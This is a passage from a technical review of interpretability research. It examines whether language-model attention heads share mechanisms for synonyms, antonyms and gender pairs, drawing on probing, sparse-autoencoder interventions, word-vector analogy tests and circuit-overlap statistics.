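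Claude does use separate heads for another distinction, whether a colour matches an object or not. Kamath and colleagues asked it in separate prompts whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. Heads they call concordance heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and discordance heads attended to it when the colour didn't. Changing the colour features on the query side reduced attention in the concordance heads, increased it in the discordance heads, and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head from either set could also flip the answer.

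The concordance heads' QK matrices had mostly positive eigenvalues, and the discordance heads' had mostly negative ones. Each set also behaved on simple sums as it did on colours, so neither is specific to colours. A model could handle synonyms and opposites with a similar pair of sets, though nobody has shown that Claude's concordance heads help find synonyms. Kamath and colleagues warn that they label a head by its role on the prompt they are studying, and that it will generally have other roles on other prompts.

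The number of heads involved depends on how the model was trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version that was trained further to make its attention sparse. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the traced mechanism involved more than forty heads in the original and five in the sparse version. Over a wider set of prompts, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the measured influence. Comparing the heads for synonyms with those for opposites should be easier in such a model, but the extra training could also change which relations share heads.

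### Probes and what they leave out

Diera and Scherp looked for a relation signal by training a probe on pairs of words. At its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe recognised 98% of opposites and 74% of synonyms, while guessing among the five options would give about 20%. The probe recognised opposites more reliably than synonyms in all three models, so the models' representations seem to mark opposition more clearly than synonymy.

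Diera and Scherp also trained probes separately on the outputs of the attention layers and of the MLPs. In Llama 3.1, the probes did slightly better on MLP outputs, while in the two smaller models they mostly did about equally well on both. Probes on the full residual stream after each layer generally did best. An MLP's output can contain information that attention heads delivered to it, so these results don't show that MLPs, rather than heads, work out the relation. Diera and Scherp also averaged the activations over every token in the sentence, which hides where in the sentence the information was.

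They then used sparse autoencoders to intervene on the probe's inputs. For each relation in Llama 3.1, they selected the 256 features with the largest weights in the probe.

| Result in Llama 3.1, at the layer with the largest effect | Opposites | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pairs that the probe newly assigned to the relation when the features were added (net change) | 79% | 66% |
| Pairs of the relation that lost their correct label when the features were removed | 62% | 24% |

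Random features had less than a tenth of the effect of the selected ones. In GPT-2, even the selected features had little effect. Across all four relations, adding them changed at most 9% of labels and removing them changed at most 14%.

The results for Llama look like evidence that these features cause the model to treat a pair as opposites, but the experiment measured only the probe. For one relation, a linear probe calculates

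$$s = b + \sum_i w_i\,z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its weight in the probe, and $b$ is a constant. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the score by exactly $-w_i z_i$. Diera and Scherp chose the features whose weights were largest, so a large change in the score follows almost directly from the choice, and random features naturally do less.

The formula doesn't include the model's later layers or its predicted word, so the result would be the same if those layers ignored the features. Diera and Scherp therefore don't claim any effect on the predicted word. In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, replacing the antonym features changed the model's answer.

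The gap between 62% and 24% still suggests that information about synonyms is spread over more features than information about opposites, so removing a few hundred does less damage. A search for a compact set of "synonym features" in Llama may therefore miss much of that information.

### Reversing the sentiment of a sentence

*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) traces both the sentiment word and the instruction to reverse it, so it comes closer to explaining how a model produces an opposite. The researchers gave models prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", where the answer should be a word like "bad". They measured how much each component raised the score of the negative word relative to the positive one, or the reverse when the prompt went from negative to positive. Three heads in GPT-2 illustrate the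 main roles.

| Head in GPT-2 | Attention from the last token | Effect on the preference for "bad" over "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 5, layer 7 | 0.57 to "Negative" | Raises it |
| Head 7, layer 9 | 0.30 to "good" | Raises it |
| Head 1, layer 10 | 0.54 to "good" | Lowers it |

The first head carries the instruction. The other two attend to the same word but have opposite effects on the answer. Their attention patterns alone would suggest that they have the same function.

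In GPT-2, the attention layers tended to preserve the original sentiment, while the MLPs tended to change it. Nguyen and colleagues traced a path from the word "Negative" through head 5 in layer 7 to the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 at the last token, where the model combines the instruction with information that other heads have brought from "good". This broadly matches the shared-route account, in which a relation signal meets the word at the end of the prompt. But Pythia-410M and Llama 3.2 1B seemed to rely more on attention to change the sentiment, so the pattern in GPT-2 may not hold in other models.

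A variant of the task ended with "This movie is not", which made "good" the right answer. Most of the heads that had lowered the score for the right answer now raised it, and vice versa. Head 1 in layer 10 promoted "good" in both cases, so its behavior may not have changed even though the right answer had. It is a plausible example of a head that promotes a word regardless of the operation.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the heads' roles by multiplying what they read from a chosen word by a constant. GPT-2 became more likely to prefer the negative word when they strengthened the effect of "Negative" in head 5 of layer 7, and also when they multiplied what head 1 in layer 10 read from "good" by a negative number. The second result does not establish that a copying head can be turned into a reversing one, because they measured the difference between two scores, and lowering the score of "good"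 increases that difference even if the score of "bad" doesn't rise.

A free-writing test gives better evidence about the instruction. The researchers asked GPT-2 to rewrite film-review sentences with the opposite sentiment. When they amplified head 5 in layer 7 at the sentiment label, the share of rewrites that a classifier judged to have changed sentiment rose from under 50% to over 90%, while the number of edits changed by less than 10%.

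"Good" and "bad" are gradable opposites, but the task didn't always require a word's own opposite. The researchers paired each of ten positive adjectives with each of ten negative ones, so the model could succeed by finding any suitable word with the other sentiment. The study also had no synonym task, so it can't show whether the same heads would carry "good" when the model has to answer "great".

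*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines five attention heads in Gemma 3 12B whose outputs change when a prompt contains a negation. On 1,540 pairs of prompts, the researchers restored these heads' outputs to what they had been without the negation. This moved the balance between the original answer and its alternative 21.4% of the way back, compared with 2.1% for random sets of five heads. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%, so the advantage over random heads was smaller.

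In one example, the model originally answered "Red" and, under negation, answered "Blue". One of the heads suppressed "Red" but promoted words related to black, so some other component must have supplied "Blue". If opposites work in a similar way, the heads that suppress "small" may not be the ones that promote "large". A head that suppresses the word in the prompt could serve any relation whose answer must differ from that word, including gender pairs, without containing any information about what the answer should be.

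## Gender pairs: word arithmetic and the heads that carry gender

Most experiments on attention heads leave out gender pairs, so the best-known evidence about "king" and "queen" is older and concerns the geometry of word vectors. That evidence is still relevant to attention heads because they read and write vectors. If every gender pair differs along the same direction, a single head could in principle handle them all.

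### The parallelogram

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the underlying idea in 1973, according to *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017). If "man" is to "woman" as "king" is to "queen", the four vectors should form a parallelogram, with the same step leading from "man" to "woman" as from "king" to "queen". In that case,

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

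Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported this result for the input vectors of recurrent neural network language models, which predate transformers. They trained the models on 320 million words of broadcast news. To answer questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", they scaled the vectors to length 1, calculated $b - a + c$, and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result.

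Mikolov and colleagues tested word arithmetic on 8,000 grammar questions, such as "see" is to "saw" as "return" is to what. Their best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, while guessing would almost never succeed. The vectors also beat the best earlier system at ranking word pairs by how well they fit various relations of meaning. They used gender pairs only as an illustration, reporting that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands very close to "queen", and gave no accuracy for gender pairs as a group.

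### Why the usual test flatters the result

The programs that run this test usually rule out "king", "man" and "woman" as answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the standard implementations enforce this rule in their code and that few people seem to know about it.

Suppose the distance from "king" to "queen" is 1, and the step from "man" to "woman" points in the same direction but is only 0.3 long. Adding that step to "king" gives a point 0.3 from "king" and 0.7 from "queen", so the nearest word is "king". If the rule excludes "king", the answer becomes "queen" and the test counts a success.

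Real vectors behave much like this. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) used the Google analogy test set, which has 14 kinds of question and includes 506 questions about gender. When he allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word was the one in the position of "king" for 93% of all questions and the one in the position of "woman" for another 5%. Nissim and colleagues ran the same test set on different vectors, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21% when they allowed the question's own words as answers. A typical answer was that man is to king as woman is to king. Accuracy fell less, from 75% to 47%, with a variant of the method that multiplies similarities instead of adding them.

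Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same pattern on a harder set of 98,000 questions about 40 relations, including synonyms, antonyms and male-female pairs. The method worked best when the answer was already close to the word in the position of "king". Pairs with the same relation also had noticeably different offsets (the difference between the two words' vectors). For example, when Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten pairs such as "tell" and "retell", only one pair produced "remarry". The others produced words such as "marries" and "fiancée".

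The offset still contributes information. Linzen compared the full method with a simpler one that ignores "man" and "woman" and returns the nearest neighbour of "king". In the vectors with the highest overall score, the full method was right 60% of the time and the simpler one about 24%. The offset's contribution varied a great deal, though. On plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and even adding the offset in the wrong direction gave the right answer 45% of the time.

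The same weakness makes it hard to tell what an offset represents. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that the best answer to "man is to apple as woman is to what?" is "apples". The offset from "man" to "woman" solved 76% of the test set's plural questions, although it has nothing to do with plurals. It only had to move each singular word slightly, because the ban on input words excluded the singular itself and left the plural as the nearest word.

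This calls for caution when testing the shared-reversal account with word arithmetic. "Large" and "small" are close together in most vector spaces, so adding the man-to-woman step to "large" might well produce "small". To count as evidence that one operation handles both gender and size, the gender step would have to do better than both a random step of the same length and no step at all.

Rogers and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't rely on a single offset. It learns from a list of examples what female words have in common, then looks for the female word closest to "king". This was much more accurate than the standard method, and allowing the input words as answers reduced its accuracy only a little. However, the answers have to form a coherent class. Rogers and colleagues note that synonyms don't, and opposites probably don't either. "Sister", "queen" and "actress" are all female,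 but it is hard to say what "small", "cold" and "late" have in common that "large", "hot" and "early" lack.

### Why word statistics produce offsets

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain how such offsets can arise from counts of which words appear near each other. Their model gives each word a list of attributes with two possible values, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not. They assume that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. Gender then changes the contexts of "king" and "man" by the same factor, so that for any nearby word $\chi$,

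$$\frac{p(\chi \mid \text{king})}{p(\chi \mid \text{queen})} = \frac{p(\chi \mid \text{man})}{p(\chi \mid \text{woman})}$$

Independent effects multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In the simplest case, where both values of every attribute are equally common, the result is

$$\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} = \text{constant} + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}$$

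Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together, $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is 1 or −1 depending on word $i$'s value for attribute $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how strongly that attribute affects the context. Methods such as GloVe, a standard way to make word vectors, fit vectors so that their dot products match the left-hand side. If we ignore the constant, one solution gives word $i$ the coordinate $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha_i^{(k)}$ for each attribute.

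Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 for gender and 0.25 for royalty. Then "king" is at (1, 0.5), "man" at (1, −0.5), "woman" at (−1, −0.5) and "queen" at (−1, 0.5). Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (−1, 0.5), which is the position of "queen".

The model also explains why, surprisingly, the parallelogram survives when researchers remove from the corpus every pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart. The position of "queen" depends on the contexts it shares with all other words, so losing those it shares with "king" changes little. Korchinski and colleagues found that the model's predictions agreed well with word counts from Wikipedia. The assumption that attributes are independent is only approximately true of real words, but the results held when the researchers added noise and removed most of the vocabulary.

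They don't apply the model to gradable opposites, but it suggests two reasons why opposites should fit the parallelogram less well than gender pairs. First, the distance between two words that differ only in attribute $k$ is $2\sqrt{\gamma_k}$. Since "large" and "small" appear in similar contexts, $\gamma$ should be small for size polarity, making the offset so short that noise can easily obscure it. Second, "large" and "small" differ in size, while "hot" and "cold" differ in temperature. Unless both scales share some more general attribute, the step from "hot" to "cold" won't lead from "large" to "small". "King" and "queen", by contrast, differ in the same attribute as "man" and "woman".

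### Arithmetic in the output of concept heads

The vectors discussed so far each represent a word in isolation. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested whether the parallelogram also holds in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B (2023), and connected it to particular heads. They suspected that spelling, grammar and other information in the residual stream obscures a word's meaning, and that concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words, could filter out this other information.

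To build such a filter, the researchers added up the OV matrices of the 80 strongest concept induction heads to make what they call a concept lens:

$$L = \sum_{h \in C} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}$$

where $C$ is the set of 80 heads. To test the pair "uncle" and "aunt" against another pair, they ran the model on each word after a fixed phrase, such as "Did you talk to her uncle", and took the residual stream at the last token of the word. They multiplied each vector by $L$, did the arithmetic, and checked whether the nearest word was the right one. For comparison, they repeated the test with the raw residual stream, with a lens made from heads that copy exact tokens, and with a lens made from all the model's heads.

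The concept lens raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. These figures accompany an example about capital cities ("Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" gives "Beijing") and shouldn't be read as gender scores. In Feucht and colleagues' plots of individual tasks, the concept lens beat all three alternatives on family words such as "uncle" and "aunt". The lens for exact tokens did best on grammatical changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

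This test is stricter than the classic one because it allows the input words as answers, and on some grammatical tasks the wrong answers were often input words. It is also easier in one way, because the candidates are only the words in the same task. The 506 gender questions in the Google set come from 23 pairs, so the correct word competes with at most 45 others instead of a whole vocabulary.

In earlier ablations, Llama 2 7B became less accurate on synonyms and antonyms without its concept induction heads. In the 2025 word arithmetic, these heads, taken together, also passed on a word's gender in a consistent direction. If they passed on only that "uncle" is a kinship term, "uncle" and "aunt" would look the same through the lens and the arithmetic would fail. Its success is evidence against the simplest relatedness account for this group of heads and fits the shared-route account.

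The word arithmetic doesn't show that any of these heads turns "uncle" into "aunt", because the researchers did the adding and subtracting themselves, outside the model. It also can't show whether the heads copy gender or reverse it, because four vectors that form a parallelogram still form one after multiplication by any matrix, including one that flips the sign of the gender direction. The lens also sums 80 heads, so a few of them might carry all the gender information while others carry size or temperature.

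The lens may also filter out less than the word "subspace" implies. With 80 heads, the summed matrix has full rank, so no direction in the residual stream is lost completely. Feucht and colleagues therefore kept only the matrix's strongest directions and found that accuracy held up with 256 of the 4,096. The relevant information thus occupies a fairly small part of the space, but they don't report whether gender and other relations use the same part.

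Feucht and colleagues also ran the test on opposites and synonyms. One list, from the Google set, contains opposites made with a prefix, such as "likely" and "unlikely". Two more come from Todd and colleagues, one of antonyms such as "wish" and "regret" and one of synonyms such as "dangerous" and "hazardous". These results also appear only in plots. Feucht and colleagues didn't expect the parallelogram to work for opposites, because an offset can't capture a relation that runs in both directions.

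### Adding an offset and reversing a property

A fixed offset can't swap gender in both directions, for the same reason it can't explain the antonym function vector. This isn't a problem for gender pairs in these tests because the lists always put the male word first, so the offset only has to represent the step from male to female. The prefixed opposites are also in a fixed order, with "likely" before "unlikely", so a constant offset for negation could in principle have handled them too. Whether a relation looks like an offset therefore depends partly on how the researchers ordered the pairs.

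The difference between the two operations is easiest to see with a single coordinate for gender, where 1 is male and −1 is female.

| Starting word | Gender coordinate | After adding the offset −2 | After reversing the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | −1 (queen) | −1 (queen) |
| queen | −1 | −3 | 1 (king) |
| monarch | 0 | −2 | 0 (monarch) |

Both operations turn "king" into "queen", but the offset pushes "queen" further in the female direction, where the nearest word may still be "queen". It also makes "monarch" female, while the reversal leaves it alone. In general, if $\hat{u}$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of gender, the reversal is

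$$R = I - 2\,\hat{u}\hat{u}^\top$$

which keeps everything about a word except its position along $\hat{u}$. The toy head that reverses polarity and gender does this for two directions at once.

Linzen ran the analogies backwards, and accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. But this didn't test whether a single offset works in both directions, because running a question backwards also reverses the offset. The step from "woman" to "man" takes "queen" to "king", while getting from "king" to "queen" takes the opposite vector. A model that used these vectors would need some way to choose between them, such as a signal for which gender the answer should have. Rogers and colleagues raise the same ambiguity in a footnote, asking whether "man" minus "woman" stands for femaleness, maleness or a change of gender.

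The wording of the prompt may decide which operation the attention heads need to perform. "The female counterpart of king is" includes the gender of the answer. One head could carry "female" to the end of the prompt while another carries "king", and later layers could combine the two without reversing anything. With "The opposite of large is", the model has to work out from "large" which end of the scale the answer is at, so it needs an operation that depends on the word. Success on both prompts would therefore be weak evidence of a shared reversal. A prompt for the counterpart "of the other gender", without naming that gender, would be a closer match to a prompt for an opposite.

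### Antonyms as algebra in several directions

A model could also combine copying in some directions with reversal in others. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, describe antonyms in a form that allows for this. They gave six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, prompts with five examples of a task, such as five pairs of antonyms. They then found the 30 directions along which the residual stream varied most. For each direction, they tested whether a simple formula predicts the position of the answer:

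$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma$$

where $q$ is the position of the word in the question, $s$ is the position of the separator between question and answer, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to 1,000 examples.

If $\alpha$ is 1 and the rest of the formula is the same for every word, the formula gives the parallelogram's constant offset. If $\alpha$ is −1 along a polarity direction, the formula describes a reversal, which takes "large" to "small" and "small" to "large".

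Lee and Vijayan measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 for a useless one. The average $R^2$ over the three best fits in each model was 0.86 to 0.97 for antonyms and 0.80 to 0.97 for synonyms. When they shuffled the answers, $R^2$ never exceeded 0.02. They conclude that models can solve such tasks with simple algebra along a few directions.

However, the high scores for antonyms don't show a reversal. If a direction represented polarity perfectly, antonyms would give $\alpha = -1$ and synonyms would give $\alpha = 1$, but both would have an $R^2$ of 1. The sign of $\alpha$ distinguishes the two, and the paper reports the quality of the fits but not the fitted constants.

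The question word may also contribute little. The separator comes just before the answer, so the model predicts the answer there, and the separator's vector may already contain it by the later layers. The formula would then fit well because of $\beta s$, even with $\alpha$ close to zero. The fits did improve in later layers, as one would expect in that case, although Lee and Vijayan interpret the improvement as the model gradually building a space in which the algebra works.

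They also intervened on four of the models by doubling the separator's position along the three best-fitting directions, in five of the middle or later layers. In three models, this changed at least 96% of the answers, compared with at most 25% for equally large changes along the three worst-fitting directions. In Gemma, it changed between 9% and 72% of the answers, depending on the task. The tasks were matching people to sports, countries to capitals and products to companies, so the intervention does not show whether the directions for antonyms affect answers in the same way. The study includes no gender pairs.

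### Heads that carry gender to a pronoun

Causal research on gender and attention heads has mostly studied how a model chooses between "he" and "she" or connects a pronoun to a person, rather than how it handles gender pairs. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined this in GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the pronoun could refer to either person, and swapped "she" for "he". They then measured how much of the resulting change in the relative probabilities of continuations came from changes in where each head attended. A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for most of the effect.

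*Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* (Mathwin, Corlouer and colleagues, 2023) outlines a circuit that predicts the pronoun at the end of a rhetorical question about a named person, as in "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't he". The 2025 work on concept subspaces uses a larger model but includes no ablation or patching for gender.

Choosing a pronoun is a different task from turning "king" into "queen". To continue "The king lost his crown because" with "he", the model needs only the gender of "king", so a head that passes on gender and nothing else would be enough. To turn "king" into "queen", the model has to keep the royalty and change the gender. The same head would supply the wrong gender and omit the rest of the meaning.

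"Nurse" isn't female by definition, as "queen" is, so a head that links "nurse" with "she" may reflect a stereotype learned from text. The heads that matter for stereotypes could also carry the gender of "queen", but a bias study that tests only professions can't show whether they do.

### Gender pairs and opposites in the same heads

None of these studies directly compares gender pairs with gradable opposites by taking both through the same heads, or along the same directions, and measuring the effect on each. Rogers and colleagues include both relations in their test set, but they worked with word vectors, which have no attention heads. Feucht and colleagues come closest, using one set of heads for family words, antonyms and synonyms. However, they measured how well each relation fits a parallelogram, which is a poor test of opposites, and they didn't remove or patch any heads. Luger and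 colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match opposites and heads that match "aunt" with "uncle", but they didn't establish whether any head does both.

The shared-route account has some support, because heads that help with synonyms and antonyms in Llama 2 7B also pass on gender. The shared-reversal account has no comparable support. The parallelogram is the main evidence that gender pairs share a structure, but that structure is an offset, and adding the same offset can't turn each word in a pair of opposites into the other.

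If someone found a direction that served both opposites and gender pairs, stereotypes could be responsible. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), a study of bias in word vectors, gives raters an example of a stereotype that pairs "tall" with "man" and "short" with "woman". If a model has learned that association, the step from "tall" to "short" will point partly in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". Heads that read that direction would then respond to both pairs without containing a general operation for reversing a property. Pairs such as "early" and "late", which have no obvious link to gender, would make a safer comparison.

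## How to tell a shared mechanism from coincidental overlap

Researchers could compare opposites with gender pairs directly by ranking a model's heads for each relation and seeing which rank near the top for both. Some heads will overlap by chance, and others may overlap for reasons that have little to do with what the words mean.

### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose a model has $N$ heads and researchers list the top $n$ for each of two relations. If both lists were random, the probability that they share exactly $k$ heads would be

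$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{n}{k}\binom{N-n}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution. The numerator counts the possible second lists that contain exactly $k$ heads from the first, and the denominator counts all possible second lists. The average overlap is $n^2/N$.

The table applies the formula to lists of 20 heads in a model with 1,024.

| What the random lists draw from | Average number of shared heads | Chance of sharing three or more |
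|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads | 0.39 | 0.59% |
| The 320 heads in ten middle layers | 1.25 | 12.0% |
| 256 groups of four heads, with five whole groups on each list | 0.39 | 9.5% |

An overlap of three heads looks significant if every head in the model was equally likely to make the lists, but it is unremarkable if only heads in the middle layers ever score well on tasks about words. Comparing three relations also gives three pairs of lists that could overlap. With 320 eligible heads, the chance that at least one pair shares three or more heads by coincidence is roughly a third.

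The last row of the table matters for models like Llama 3.1, whose heads share weights within groups of four. If the heads in a group tend to qualify together, two lists that include the same group have four heads in common.

A fair random list of heads should resemble the real list in everything but the relation. Each random head should come from the same layer as the head it replaces, and heads that share weights should be selected as a group.

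### How much overlap one mechanism produces

Even if two relations use the same heads, their lists of heads won't match perfectly, because two lists for a single relation don't match either. Studies of this problem mostly look at circuits, which are sets of components and connections that account for a model's behaviour on one task. They usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of 20 heads that share 10 contain 30 distinct heads, so their index is 0.33.

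Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when researchers resample the prompts and repeat the search. Averaged over three small models and three tasks, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.561, which for lists of 20 would mean about 14 shared heads. The choice of method sometimes mattered more. On one task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, changing two search settings produced a circuit with an index of only 0.086 against the typical one. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest a minimum average index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) develops guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the examples that define a concept change.

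A simple check is to split the opposites into two halves and rank the heads on each. If the halves share 12 of their top 20 heads, 12 is about the most overlap to expect between opposites and any other relation. Synonyms that share 11 heads with opposites would then be almost as close as possible. But if the country-to-capital relation also shares 10 with opposites, most of that overlap isn't specific to word meanings.

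Low overlap is also hard to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Five Pythia models had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence of words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable, so the model appeared to use slightly different circuits for rare and common words.

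To find out whether those differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for every condition. They then added the connections specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the band itself}}$$

A value near 0 would mean that the added connections helped only with their own band. The values ranged from 81% to 97%, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped with common ones almost as much.

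Such a result would be meaningless if the tests couldn't detect real specialisation, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. The tests detected specialisation in all six models where ablations showed that the rules relied on different components. The main results concern literal copying, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, and may not extend to word meanings.

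Without a similar test, two nearly separate lists of heads for synonyms and opposites would be weak evidence that different heads handle them. Researchers could start with the heads on both lists, add those found only for opposites, and see whether the model improves as much on synonyms. The answer may vary from case to case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined one task in one model and found that different but defensible choices of method produced circuits that differed in both structure and function, although they were more alike than random circuits of the same size.

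### Ordinary reasons for a head to be on both lists

Overlap can exceed chance without showing that two relations share a mechanism. Each of the likely explanations has its own control.

| Why a head might rank highly for two relations | Control |
|---|---|
| It carries whatever task the examples in the prompt show | An unrelated task in the same format, such as country to capital |
| It responds to words that appear in similar contexts | Related words that are neither synonyms nor opposites, such as "small" and "size" |
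| It responds to the wording or layout of the prompt | The same relation in several formats |
| It promotes one type of answer, such as adjectives | A task with the same type of answer but no relation, such as repeating the adjective |
| It responds to common words more than rare ones | Word pairs matched for frequency |
| It has several unrelated jobs | Tests that remove one part of the head at a time |

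A head may be involved in several relations because it helps with many kinds of task. Function-vector heads, for example, help with translations and plurals as well as opposites. A head may also depend on the prompt's layout, which testing several formats can rule out. Some heads represent a relation in much the same way across formats. Many heads implement more than one relation according to Elhelo and Geva's scores, but showing that this reflects a shared mechanism would require ruling out each of these explanations.

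Two tasks may use the same heads only because they require the same type of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected heads using symbolic prompts, tested them on ordinary-language versions of the task, and found evidence of partial reuse. But both versions ended with a "yes" or "no", and the paper notes that the comparison therefore can't separate shared weighing of the evidence from shared processing of the answer.

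Synonyms and opposites might share more heads with each other than with gender pairs simply because their answers are alike. A synonym and an opposite of "small" are both adjectives of size, while the female counterpart of "king" is a noun for a person. This would make the shared-reversal account look weaker than it is. Opposites that are also nouns for people, such as "friend" and "enemy", would be a useful additional comparison, though they aren't the clearest gradable opposites.

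### Heads with several jobs

A head can be important for two relations because it does two unrelated things. Luger and colleagues found a clear example in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found that the head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also links the pieces of words and years that the model splits up, such as "interpret" and "ability", or "1" and "776" in 1776.

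To check whether these were separate behaviours, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the strongest examples and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. The researchers also found that features for years interacted only with other features for years.

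A head in the middle layers gave the opposite result, with its vectors forming a single cloud. Earlier work had described this head as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but it was also active in dialogues and when the model classified sentiment. In each example, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

Each kind of text involved different features, which were almost perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the head's $W_K$ matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head performs one general function, but they aren't fully convinced and checked only a handful of examples.

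A head that handles both opposites and gender pairs might resemble either of these two heads. If it resembles the line-width head, its vectors for "large" and "small" will form one cluster and those for "king" and "queen" another. If it resembles the answer-selection head, it may bring size and gender together internally even though they are separate in the residual stream. That would fit the shared-reversal account, but a search for a common direction in the residual stream would miss it. The clusters can only suggest a hypothesis, because principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that affect the model's answers.

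Heads with several functions seem to be common, at least in small models. A 2024 survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small examined the ten sparse autoencoder features that each head writes most strongly. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. The survey also used ablation to confirm that one head has several functions. Removing head 2 in layer 10 made the model worse at both copying numbers and completing web addresses. Ten features are a small sample, so even the 14 heads may have other functions.

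The survey described head 5 in layer 7 as having many functions, including tracking family relationships. If Nguyen and colleagues used the same version of GPT-2 and numbered its heads the same way, this head also carries the instruction to reverse a sentiment in their experiments. A head with several functions could easily appear on lists for both gender pairs and opposites without performing any operation that the two relations share.

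One job can also be divided among several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer, using features that could each draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. They also found signs that some information is spread across layers. They describe all these results as preliminary. If synonyms and opposites share a mechanism distributed in this way, small differences in the prompts could make different heads rank highest for each relation.

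### A case where two tasks reuse the same heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) shows how to go beyond counting shared heads. It compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 384 attention heads. In one, a sentence introduces Matthew and Robert, and the model must complete the next sentence, "Robert gave a ring to", with "Matthew". In the other, the model reads a description of three coloured objects and must name the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it, although they look quite different.

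Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both. The circuits contained 29 and 28 heads, and random sets of those sizes would share about two.

For comparison, the model also had to complete the later year in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and, in a separate task, name capital cities. The circuit for each task shared only four components with the circuit for colours, an overlap of roughly 10% by the same calculation that gave 78%. But four of the seven heads that copied the final answer in the capitals task also did so for names and colours. An unrelated task can therefore share most of the heads at one stage, so it makes sense to compare each stage separately.

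GPT-2 Medium named the right colour 49.6% of the time. In the names task, three inhibition heads stop later heads from attending to the wrong name. On colours, these heads were active but spread their attention over all the options. The researchers forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the probability of whatever word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

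The rise in accuracy alone is weak evidence of reuse, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend. The fourth head could then rule out the wrong colours directly, and changing only that head raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the three inhibition heads gave stronger evidence. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the later heads that copy the answer attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. The connection between the inhibition heads and the copying heads therefore works in both tasks.

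The inhibition heads weren't among the important heads for colours, but they could work on that task once they attended to the right words. Similarly, a head that isn't among the important heads for synonyms might still be able to handle them.

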